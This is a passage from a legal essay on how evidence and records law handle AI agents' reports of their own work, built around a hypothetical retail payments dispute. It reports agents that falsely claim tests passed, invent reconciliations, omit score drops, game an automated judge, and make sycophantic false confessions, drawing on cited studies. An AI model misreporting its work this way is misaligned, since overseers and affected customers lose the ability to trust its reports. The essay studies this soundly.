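In his forthcoming article *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, looks to hearsay law instead. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces part of the abstract. Bellin considers the existing rules largely adequate, because experts must show that their AI tools are reliable and courts have ways to deal with forgeries. But he says no rule squarely prevents a witness who is not an expert, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded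 that the defendant committed the crime.

In the payments dispute, the engineer could testify that the agent told her all the tests had passed. The same statement from a colleague would be hearsay. If a court applied that rule to the agent, it would exclude the statement unless an exception covered it, and the retailer would have more reason to produce the test output itself.

The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. According to Furman's report, this is because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That reason is not very convincing, since courts exclude many statements by dead people precisely because nobody can cross-examine them. The wording of Rule 801 is a better argument, as is the difficulty of finding suitable exceptions if the rule did apply. The exception for business records requires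 information from someone with knowledge, and a court might decide that a model is not "someone". It could then exclude useful reports along with worthless ones.

The case for treating the narrative as expert opinion is strongest where it contains a technical judgment. Suppose the model wrote during the run that one failing test had nothing to do with payments. An engineer who gave that opinion in court would probably have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and a reliable method. It would be strange to let the retailer avoid that requirement by printing the model's statement instead of calling an engineer.

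An ordinary witness who had seen the screen could say "All tests passed" without being an expert, so Rule 702 would apply more readily to the model's explanation of a failure than to its claim that there were no failures. No single category fits the whole narrative, and the plain factual claim, which the retailer most wants to rely on, could fall outside both the hearsay rule and the expert rule.

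### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee has tried to close part of this gap with a proposed Rule 707. In May 2025 it voted 8 to 1 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft borrowed four requirements from Rule 702: the evidence had to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

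At present, a party offering an AI projection of its financial losses usually has to show only that the projection is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). The committee revised its draft in several ways after public comment.

| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave it | The product of artificial intelligence, on the same conditions |
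| Exemption | Output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers | Facts of which a court may take judicial notice |
| Proof | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same requirements, ordinarily through an expert; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | None in the rule's text | Reasonable notice before the evidence is admissible |

Under the revised version, the model's opinion about the failing test would probably need an expert to support it. The rule's draft note lists what a court should consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the proponent has not shown that the output is reliable. The proponent can overcome that with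 an expert's account of the training and validation studies showing a low error rate. The claim that all tests passed might fall outside the rule, because a human witness could make it without being an expert.

Of the 59 written comments on the draft rule received by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony. Plaintiffs' lawyers in the American Association for Justice feared that the term "machine-generated" would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others warned that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts.

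Another objection, closer to Roth's argument, was that judges would have to translate terms meant for human experts into terms for models and algorithms. The submission that raised it, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing, urged the committee to write standards for machine opinions directly. The committee kept Rule 702's requirements, partly because an expert who relied on AI output would otherwise face two different standards.

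At the meeting on May 7, 2026, the Justice Department said it would prefer not to have a Rule 707. It thought the problem had not yet arisen and that judges already had enough power to deal with it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that her colleagues were already encountering such evidence. She distinguished an exact copy of a phone's contents from an AI tool's conclusions about the relationships between the people in it. Roth agreed and noted that a judge could currently admit such conclusions through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

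The committee agreed unanimously not to seek another round of public comment yet and to discuss the revised rule with technical experts and lawyers in the autumn. The judiciary's next set of proposals, published in August in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), included Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707.

When the expert panels met in Boston on October 15, the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). An agent log would be hard to classify because it mixes an ordinary test runner's count with a language model's reading of that count. In November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI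 rules. Even if the committee revives it, change will be slow. Furman told the May meeting that a rule on faked evidence published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On that timetable, a Rule 707 published a year later could not take effect before December 2029.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

England and Wales once had a stricter rule for computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It considered the requirement burdensome and accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious or the result of bad data. The repeal took effect in 2000 and left the courts with a common law presumption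 that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

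In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing £74,609, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her defence had argued that the Horizon computer system might be at fault and had sought more data about it. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, neither of them neutral, held the information that could have shown whether the system was at fault.

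In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon's reliability. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

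The presumption was one of several causes. The Post Office had also withheld information it had a duty to disclose, and the presumption made that failure more damaging. A defendant needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and needed the other side's records to find that evidence. The customers in the payments dispute would be in a similar position if a court presumed that the harness worked. US law at least requires the retailer to offer some proof of accuracy under Rule 901(b)(9), though a short certificate from an engineer could be enough.

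The presumption was still law when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it, which ran from January to April 2025. Keeping section 69 would not necessarily have protected the subpostmasters, since a witness who believed in Horizon could have sworn that it was working. In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed requiring the party relying on a system to disclose its known faults and records of changes to it. Under this proposal, the retailer in the payments dispute would have to hand over the harness's bug reports before asking a court to trust the log.

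## Statements against the speaker's interest and agents' admissions of failure

A record is sometimes credible because of its content. A shopkeeper has little reason to invent an entry showing that he owes a supplier $400. The hearsay rules have an exception for such statements, and engineers reason similarly when they trust an agent's report of its own failure. But an agent has no money or liberty to lose, so its admissions deserve extra weight only if something else makes false admissions rare.

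### What Rule 804(b)(3) requires

The exception for statements against interest applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, for example because they have died or refuse to answer. Under the text that the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) adopted, the statement must be one that a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made only if they believed it, because it was so contrary to their financial or property interests, so damaging to a claim of theirs, or so likely to expose them to civil or criminal liability.

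According to the Advisory Committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), the rule rests on the assumption that people don't say things that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. In the likelihood ratio, the speaker's interest lowers the probability of hearing the statement when it is false. A driver who stopped at a red light would rarely say she had run it. Interest offers less protection against honest mistakes, although someone about to admit a damaging error will probably check first.

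Common-law courts counted only financial and property interests and did not admit a third person's confession to a crime. The committee saw in the old decisions a fear that people would fabricate confessions to clear the accused. The modern rule allows such confessions. In a criminal case, however, if a party offers a statement as one that exposes the speaker to criminal liability, corroborating circumstances must clearly indicate that it is trustworthy.

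Some courts had considered only how the speaker came to make the statement and refused to consider other evidence about whether it was true. Since December 1, 2024, judges must consider both. The committee note in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* gives the example of a third party who confesses to a crime. The judge must consider the confession's timing and spontaneity and the person's likely motives, as well as any evidence that places them near the scene or contradicts their account. This requirement wouldn't apply to the payments dispute, which is a civil case, but it makes sense to consider the same factors when judging an agent's admission.

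### Only the damaging part earns credit

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) concerns a confession that mixed admissions with accusations. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris in a rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Harris told a federal drug agent that he had instructions to leave the cocaine at a dumpster that night and that it belonged to Fredel Williamson. When the agent began to arrange a controlled delivery, Harris said he had lied about the dumpster and that Williamson had been driving ahead of him and had seen the police searching the car. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let the agent repeat Harris's statements, and Williamson was convicted.

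The Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the lower courts had not examined Harris's remarks one by one. Six justices agreed that the exception covers only remarks that individually damage the speaker. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris's statement that he knew about the cocaine would clearly qualify, since ignorance was his only possible defence. Naming Williamson did him much less harm and might even have helped him, because minor participants who cooperate often receive shorter sentences.

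The justices disagreed about how to apply that test. Justice Scalia pointed out that context can make an innocent remark damaging, as when a bank robber mentions that he had parked outside with the keys in the ignition. Justice Ginsburg and three others would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so denying involvement would have achieved little, and what he did admit helped shift the blame.

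Suppose the final report in the payments dispute had read: "All payments tests passed. One gift-card test still fails." Under the reasoning in *Williamson*, the second sentence does not support the first, though an engineer might still trust the whole report more because it seems candid. Ginsburg's point also applies if the test runner has already printed the gift-card failure where the engineer will see it, because the agent then reveals nothing new by mentioning it.

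### An opposing party's own words

If a human engineer at the retailer had written "my update charged people twice", the customers could offer the statement under Rule 801(d)(2) rather than relying on Rule 804(b)(3). Rule 801(d)(2) covers an opposing party's own statements, including those its agents or employees made about matters within the scope of their jobs. It doesn't require that the engineer be unavailable, that she knew the facts first-hand, or that her statement was damaging when she made it. Because of that last point, the committee dropped "admissions" from the rule's heading in 2011.

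According to the notes that the U.S. Government Publishing Office reprints, courts admit these statements because of the adversary system and require no guarantee of trustworthiness, since the party's responsibility for the words is enough.

Read literally, the rule doesn't let an AI agent make such a statement for the retailer, because the definition of a statement and the provision on authorised statements both refer to a person. The word "agent" in the rule doesn't settle the question, since in law it means someone with authority to act for another, and software developers borrowed it. Neither side would need the rule if a court treated the model's text as machine output, but if the court treated it like an employee's statement, only the customers could use it without an exception.

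The customers may also be able to rely on what people at the retailer did. If a party shows that it has adopted a statement or believes it, the statement counts as the party's own. An engineer who forwards the agent's apology to a customer without comment has arguably adopted the apology on the retailer's behalf. According to the committee's notes, a party's books and records can also be used against it, even if it never meant to show them to outsiders. That would help the customers if a court regarded the log as one of the retailer's records.

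In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including what its chatbot said. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the site said that he couldn't, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements, and awarded Moffatt damages for negligent misrepresentation.

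*Moffatt* supports the view that a company can't disown its software's words, but it doesn't decide the evidence question. The claimant offered the chatbot's answer to show that it was false and had misled him, so even a US court would not have needed a hearsay exception to admit it. The customers in the payments dispute would offer the agent's admission as true, and the retailer's responsibility for the agent doesn't make the admission true.

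### What could take the place of interest

A report that the update charged customers twice would cost the retailer money, but the model that wrote it would lose nothing, so the assumption behind Rule 804(b)(3) doesn't apply. The way developers train models is the best candidate for another reason to believe such a report.

One common way to train a model is to have it attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer can't distinguish finished work from work that merely looks finished, this training also rewards claims of success. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe this concern in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, citing Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the software environments in which agents work. It learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated tool results,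 which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the simulation more accurate.

If training has pushed a model towards claiming success, then when the model admits failure, something in the run must have outweighed that push, most plausibly the failure itself. On this argument, the admission is stronger evidence than a claim of success from the same model.

The argument requires only that the model seldom reports failure after a successful run, not that it fears anything. The invented agent in the likelihood-ratio example reported "all tests passed" after 90 of every 100 successful runs and 30 of every 100 failed ones. If it reported failure after all the others, it admitted failure after 70 of every 100 failed runs and 10 of every 100 successful ones. Its admissions then have a likelihood ratio of 7, compared with 3 for its claims of success.

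Suppose training made the agent more reluctant to admit failure, so that it did so after only 20 of every 100 failed runs and 1 of every 100 successful ones. It would conceal most of its failures, yet each admission would have a ratio of 20. A reader would learn almost nothing from its claims of success, which would have a ratio of 99/80, or about 1.2.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 inaccurate or unsupported claims that coding agents made in real conversations with developers, and 235 of them (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. But every case began with a user challenging the agent. Developers have more reason to challenge a fix that doesn't work than an overly negative report about one that does, so the sample probably contains too few understatements.

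### The AgentSWE audit

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents. Five models each worked on ten tasks that required a complete new agent (Creation) and five that required improving an existing one (Optimization), and 61 of the 75 runs ended with a final report. The researchers compared each report with the actions in the run's log, the files the agent delivered and the feedback it had received during development. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it. If the delivered agent later failed on unseen test cases, that alone did not count against the report.

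| Final reports | Creation | Optimization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Claimed completion and contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure and contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. In four of the six from Creation, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, the model Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as complete and validated and said that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the automated judge had scored both of the agent's development cases 5 out of 100 and reported that no citations matched.

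The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, all nine would have fallen among the 40 completion claims about 1.6% of the time. But that calculation assumes the reports are independent, and they came from five models attempting the same fifteen tasks, with one run per model and task. Even if the reports were independent, finding no contradictions in the other 21 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Nearly all the admissions came from Creation, so the study provides very little evidence about Optimization. AI agents also helped propose the labels, which the researchers then reviewed.

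A larger problem is that most of the work was poor. The agents delivered in the 50 Creation runs scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases, and 20 of them scored zero. When almost every run falls short, an agent that admits failure will almost always be right, whatever it bases the admission on. The weight of an admission depends on how often the agent also admits failure after succeeding, and this benchmark contained very few successes on which to measure that.

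The audit also checked whether the records contradicted an admission, not whether the admission was complete. An agent could truthfully report one missing feature and leave out three others. One of the nine contradicted reports had a similar problem. After trying to improve a productivity agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22. That error made the work look worse, but the report also made it look much better by leaving out four tasks whose scores had dropped in the delivered version, including one that fell from 97 to 0.

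### Admissions under pressure

The Advisory Committee warned that a person in custody may admit guilt and implicate someone else to win favour with the authorities. The same words spoken to an acquaintance would easily qualify as a statement against interest. An agent writes its final report before anyone has complained, so the report resembles the statement to an acquaintance. An answer to an angry engineer a week later is closer to the statement in custody. Developers also train models to satisfy the people they talk to, and someone who has just alleged a fault may be more satisfied with an apology than a denial.

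In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked five chat assistants factual questions and then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised and abandoned correct answers. Those models are now several generations old, and a trivia question differs from a report on logged work, because an agent that can reopen the test output can check its claim before giving way.

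In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent reported that a project's pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent listed the directory, found 10 files and corrected the figure. Anyone can verify that correction from the listing, so it doesn't matter whether the agent was also trying to please the user.

The same study began with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a challenge. The records showed what was wrong with 339 of them and were inconclusive for the other 56. These figures can't show how often agents confess to faults they didn't commit, because the researchers selected cases that earlier annotators had already labelled as inaccurate reporting. The collection would normally leave out cases where an agent apologized after a user wrongly challenged an accurate report.

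Rule 801(d)(2) does not screen out such apologies. Suppose the retailer's engineer asks the agent, "Did your update charge these people twice?" and it replies that it did and is sorry. If a court treated the reply as the retailer's own statement, the customers could use it without showing that the agent had checked anything. The retailer could argue only that the reply deserves little weight, and it would need evidence for that. It could ask the agent the same question after runs in which the bank's records show that every customer paid once, and count how often the agent confesses. If developers begin to reward models for confessing, the retailer would have to repeat the count for each new model, because an admission would no longer go against the model's training.

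## Officer certifications and criminal penalties for false records

An AI agent has no more to lose from a false claim than from an honest admission. Congress had a similar worry about companies' figures, so it made people with something to lose sign them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after an accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. It also created new crimes of tampering with records. But the criminal penalties depend on what a person knew, and an agent can put a false figure in the books without anyone knowing.

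### What the two officers sign

The officers sign two certificates. Section 302 of the Act directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require the first, in which each officer states that she has reviewed the report. She also states, "based on the officer's knowledge", that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition in all material respects. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

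The rest of this certificate covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to catch errors and fraud. The officers accept responsibility for the controls and state that they designed them so that material information from others in the company reaches the officers. They must have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

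Section 906 requires a separate written statement that the report fully complies with the securities reporting rules and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The section's criminal penalties also appear in the U.S. Code.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | The report's accuracy and the company's internal controls | The report's legal compliance and fair presentation |
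| Role of knowledge | The officer vouches for accuracy only as far as she knows | The officer vouches without that qualification, but commits a crime only if she knows the report falls short |
| Maximum penalty | None in the section itself; the SEC can sue over a false certificate | $1 million and 10 years in prison; $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful |

Both levels of punishment under section 906 require knowledge, and the section doesn't define what "willfully" adds. In criminal law the word usually means that the person also knew her conduct was unlawful.

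Under section 302, officers certify that a report is accurate to the best of their knowledge, so the certification can be true even when the report is false. A chief financial officer who hasn't been told about an invented figure can honestly state that she knows of no untrue statement. Her signature is evidence about the figure only to the extent that she would probably have heard if it were wrong, which depends on the company's internal controls.

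Materiality also limits what the certificates show. A few double charges of forty dollars would not make a large retailer's quarterly report materially false, so a reader would learn almost nothing about the payments update from even an honest and careful certificate.

### Sub-certifications and figures an agent prepared

A chief executive can't check every refund, so many companies ask managers to sign statements about their own parts of the accounts before the two officers sign for the whole. Section 302 doesn't require these sub-certifications, but they give the officers a reason to rely on their managers and make it harder for a manager to claim later that she didn't notice a problem.

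Suppose the retailer is a public company and has a second agent estimate what it owes customers in refunds at the end of the quarter. The agent reports a total of $2 million and says it reconciled the figure with the bank's records, though it never opened them. A payments accountant finds the total plausible and signs a sub-certificate. The controller, who runs the accounting department, relies on that sub-certificate and signs another. The chief financial officer and the chief executive then sign the certificates that go to the SEC.

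Without the agent, an analyst would have prepared the estimate and could have signed first. She would have known whether she had opened the bank's records, and she could have lost her job for lying about it. The accountant who now signs first didn't do the work. Four people have vouched for the figure, perhaps all honestly, but their signatures all depend on the same unsupported sentence from the agent, so they add no more weight than if the agent had repeated it.

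Changing what the accountant signs would work better than adding the agent's name, because the agent cannot lose a job or go to prison. Her sub-certificate could state that she compared the total with the bank's file and followed up every difference above $500. She knows whether she did those things, so she can be held to the statement. If she instead signs that "the refunds estimate is accurate to the best of my knowledge" without ever checking it, her statement is hard to prove false.

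Officers can't always protect themselves by refusing to look. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning of it. An officer who has read that AI agents sometimes invent reconciliations probably doesn't meet that standard for false records of this quarter's refunds. An officer who stops checking the refunds against bank records because the checks keep finding mismatches comes much closer to meeting it.

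Section 302 also requires officers to disclose fraud involving "management or other employees", and an AI agent is neither. If the accountant discovers the invented reconciliation, the officers may have no employee fraud to disclose, but they would still have to disclose any significant weakness in the controls that let the figure through.

Another section of the Act can require the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay money without proof that they knew of any misconduct. If misconduct leads to material noncompliance with the reporting rules and the company has to restate its accounts, they must repay the bonuses they received in the 12 months after the original report and any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The section requires misconduct but doesn't specify whose. A court might not accept that software can commit misconduct, in which case the SEC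 would need to identify a person at fault, such as a manager who had switched off the checks.

### From the Andersen shredding to section 1519

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed large numbers of documents as the fraud came to light. Prosecutors charged the firm under 18 U.S.C. 1512(b), which makes it a crime to knowingly and corruptly persuade someone else to withhold or alter documents needed in an official proceeding. The jury convicted the firm, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. According to the Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the appeals court said the jury didn't have to find any consciousness of wrongdoing.

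The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. "Only persons conscious of wrongdoing" can knowingly and corruptly persuade others, according to the Supreme Court's syllabus (2005). The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) describes a second requirement from the decision, that the defendant's action be linked to a particular proceeding. The reversal did little to help the firm, which had stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

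The charge was under section 1512(b), which punished a person for getting someone else to destroy documents but not for destroying them herself. Kagan (2015) explained in *Yates v. United States* that Congress wrote section 1519 mainly to close that gap, and that the drafters described Enron as "only a case study" of the law's shortcomings.

Section 1519 covers anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, mutilates, conceals, covers up or falsifies a record, document or tangible object, or "makes a false entry" in one. The person must intend to impede, obstruct or influence a federal agency's investigation or handling of a matter, or a bankruptcy case. The U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011) includes acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so the investigation need not have begun. The maximum prison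 sentence is 20 years.

A manager who knowingly inflates a sales log to win a bonus may have committed fraud, but she hasn't violated section 1519 unless she intended to influence a federal matter.

### Yates's fish and the limits of section 1512(c)

John Yates, a commercial fisherman, had undersized red grouper thrown overboard to avoid a fine. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a fish is a "tangible object" under section 1519, which lower courts had applied to a corpse and a cement mixer. A four-justice plurality limited the phrase to objects used to record or preserve information, and Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote on similar grounds. Justice Kagan and three other dissenters would have given the words their ordinary meaning. She argued that a fisherman who throws away his fish is as blameworthy as one who shreds his catch log.

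This dispute doesn't affect agent logs, because a saved log is a record on any reading of the statute, and the server that holds it exists to store information. The harder question is usually whether the tampering relates to a kind of proceeding the statute covers.

Sarbanes-Oxley also added section 1512(c), which protects evidence in an "official proceeding" and carries the same maximum sentence. According to Kagan, section 1519 covers an FBI investigation, which courts do not count as an official proceeding, but ordinarily does not cover a federal lawsuit between private parties, which is one. Section 1512(c) would therefore protect the log in the payments dispute if the customers sued in federal court, and section 1519 would protect it if a federal agency investigated the retailer's billing. Neither section would apply to a forty-dollar claim in a state small-claims court, though Kagan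 counted more than 15 states with evidence-tampering laws based on a common model code.

Section 1512(c)(1) covers altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record so that it can't serve as evidence. Section 1512(c)(2) covers anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" an official proceeding. Prosecutors used this broader clause against Joseph Fischer, whom they accused of joining the breach of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the clause covers only impairing, or trying to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding.

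In dissent, Justice Barrett read "otherwise" to mean "by other means", so the clause would also cover obstruction unrelated to evidence. The disagreement matters little for false records, because the Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) gives creating false evidence as an example of what section 1512(c)(2) still covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) mentions earlier prosecutions for falsifying evidence to influence a grand jury and for soliciting an invented confession. A manager who told an agent to generate a clean test log for use in a federal lawsuit would be doing something similar.

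Prosecutors would still have to show that she acted "corruptly." Courts haven't settled on a definition of the term, but those collected by the Congressional Research Service include an improper purpose and consciousness of wrongdoing. Federal appeals courts also require a link between her conduct and the proceeding. One trial court described this link as knowledge that the conduct would probably affect a particular proceeding.

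### A false entry that nobody knew about

In another hypothetical, some of the original agent's payments tests failed, but its final report listed them all as passed, and nobody at the retailer noticed. Sections 1519 and 1512(c) apply to "whoever" does the forbidden act, and federal law defines that word to include companies and individuals but not programs. A company can ordinarily commit a crime only through the conduct and knowledge of the people who act for it. Because no person knew that the report was false, nobody has committed either offence.

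The result changes when a person acts on the record, as these variations show.

| Event | Person at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a pass after a failure, and nobody notices | Nobody | No person knew the statement was false |
| An engineer who expects a federal investigation tells the agent to rewrite the log | The engineer | She falsifies a record in order to obstruct, with the agent as her tool |
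| The log disappears under the usual thirty-day deletion schedule before any dispute | Ordinarily nobody | Nobody meant to obstruct anything |
| An engineer hears of an investigation and leaves the schedule running so that the log disappears | Probably the engineer | She has the intent, though her lawyer would argue that doing nothing is not destroying |

The Andersen decision supports the third case, since the court accepted that managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid retention policy. In a fifth case, an engineer discovers the false sentence and gives the report to federal investigators without comment. She didn't make the entry, so prosecutors might instead charge her with concealment or the general offence of making false statements to the government.

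Agents also make it harder to prove what a person knew. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends a document to a press address after a confirmation appears under an employee's account in the chat interface. The log shows that the interface recorded a confirmation, but not what the employee understood or intended. To prove that the employee knew what the agent was sending, a prosecutor would need other evidence, perhaps the employee's messages or colleagues' testimony.

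This gives people who use agents an excuse that people who write their own records don't have. An engineer who typed "all tests passed" beneath a screen full of failures would struggle to explain it, but one who approved an agent's summary containing that claim can say she believed it, and may well have believed it.

### Books and controls

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977, requires a public company to keep books, records and accounts that accurately and fairly reflect its transactions and assets in reasonable detail. The SEC can sue the company over false books without proving that anyone knew they were false or meant to falsify them. Criminal liability requires a person to knowingly falsify the books, evade the company's internal accounting controls or fail to put those controls in place.

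If an agent enters $2 million of refunds that the company doesn't owe, the company's books are wrong, just as they would be if an employee had made the entry. The company could respond that the law requires only the level of detail and assurance that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. Under that standard, a small error that a sensible check missed might not be a violation. A company that let an agent post entries for a year without anyone checking them would have a much harder time making that argument.

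Under the same law, the controls must give reasonable assurance that management has authorised transactions, and that the company compares its recorded assets with its actual assets at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences. For a cash account, that means comparing the books with the bank's records. The agent in the refunds example claimed to have made this comparison, but the company can't satisfy the requirement merely by pointing to that claim.

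These duties cover only part of an agent's log. A false refund entry concerns the company's money, but a false statement that software tests passed usually doesn't, and it would affect the accounts only through the charges that the faulty update produced. Privately held companies mostly fall outside the rules. The retailer may still have contractual duties to its bank or face claims from its customers, and civil liability for harm may then matter more than any law about records.

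### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates logs directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the Act's term for those who operate the system.

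None of this applies yet. Zhao gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that updates a retailer's payments software probably falls into neither group, so these articles would not require its operator to keep a log. An agent that decides which customers can buy on credit might well be high-risk.

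The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the main duties on providers and deployers, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For most companies, the maximum is the higher figure in each pair. A retailer that answered a regulator by forwarding an agent's false report could face the second fine even if it didn't know the report was false, although regulators must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set the amount.

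The logging articles require records to be made and kept. Without them, an operator might have nothing to produce. But they don't make a false entry an offence in itself, and Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A harness could save the agent's invented reconciliation in full for six months and meet the retention requirement.

### False statements by AI developers

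California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates what AI developers tell the public. Companies that train the most computationally demanding models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

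New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also lets the attorney general sue large developers over false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law would cover the payments agent's report, because a sentence about a retailer's tests is not a developer's statement about the safety of its models.

SB 53's rules on false statements could apply if a developer used agents to write its safety reports. Suppose an agent reported that a model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities, but had never run the test. If the developer published that claim, it would have made a false statement to the public. SB 53 excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. That is a stricter standard than the ones in sections 906 and 1519, because a developer could sincerely but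 unreasonably believe its agent. If the developer had already found that its agents often claimed to have run tests they hadn't, publishing such a claim unchecked would be hard to defend as reasonable.

### Sentences on paper and prosecutions

How well the 20-year maximum sentence under section 1519 deters people depends partly on how likely they think they are to be caught. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement data, lists 12 prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2025, though the count seems to run only to March. Even doubled to cover a full year, that is very few given the enormous number of entries companies make that federal agencies might one day examine.

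There may be few prosecutions because the threat of prison deters most people from falsifying records, or because falsification is common but hard to detect. Prosecutors may also prefer to charge the underlying fraud. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of prosecutions without some estimate of how many false records there are. Comparisons of company reporting before and after the certification rules come closer to testing deterrence, but the people studied knew they could go to prison, so the results may not apply to AI agents.

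## Professional seals and licensed signatures

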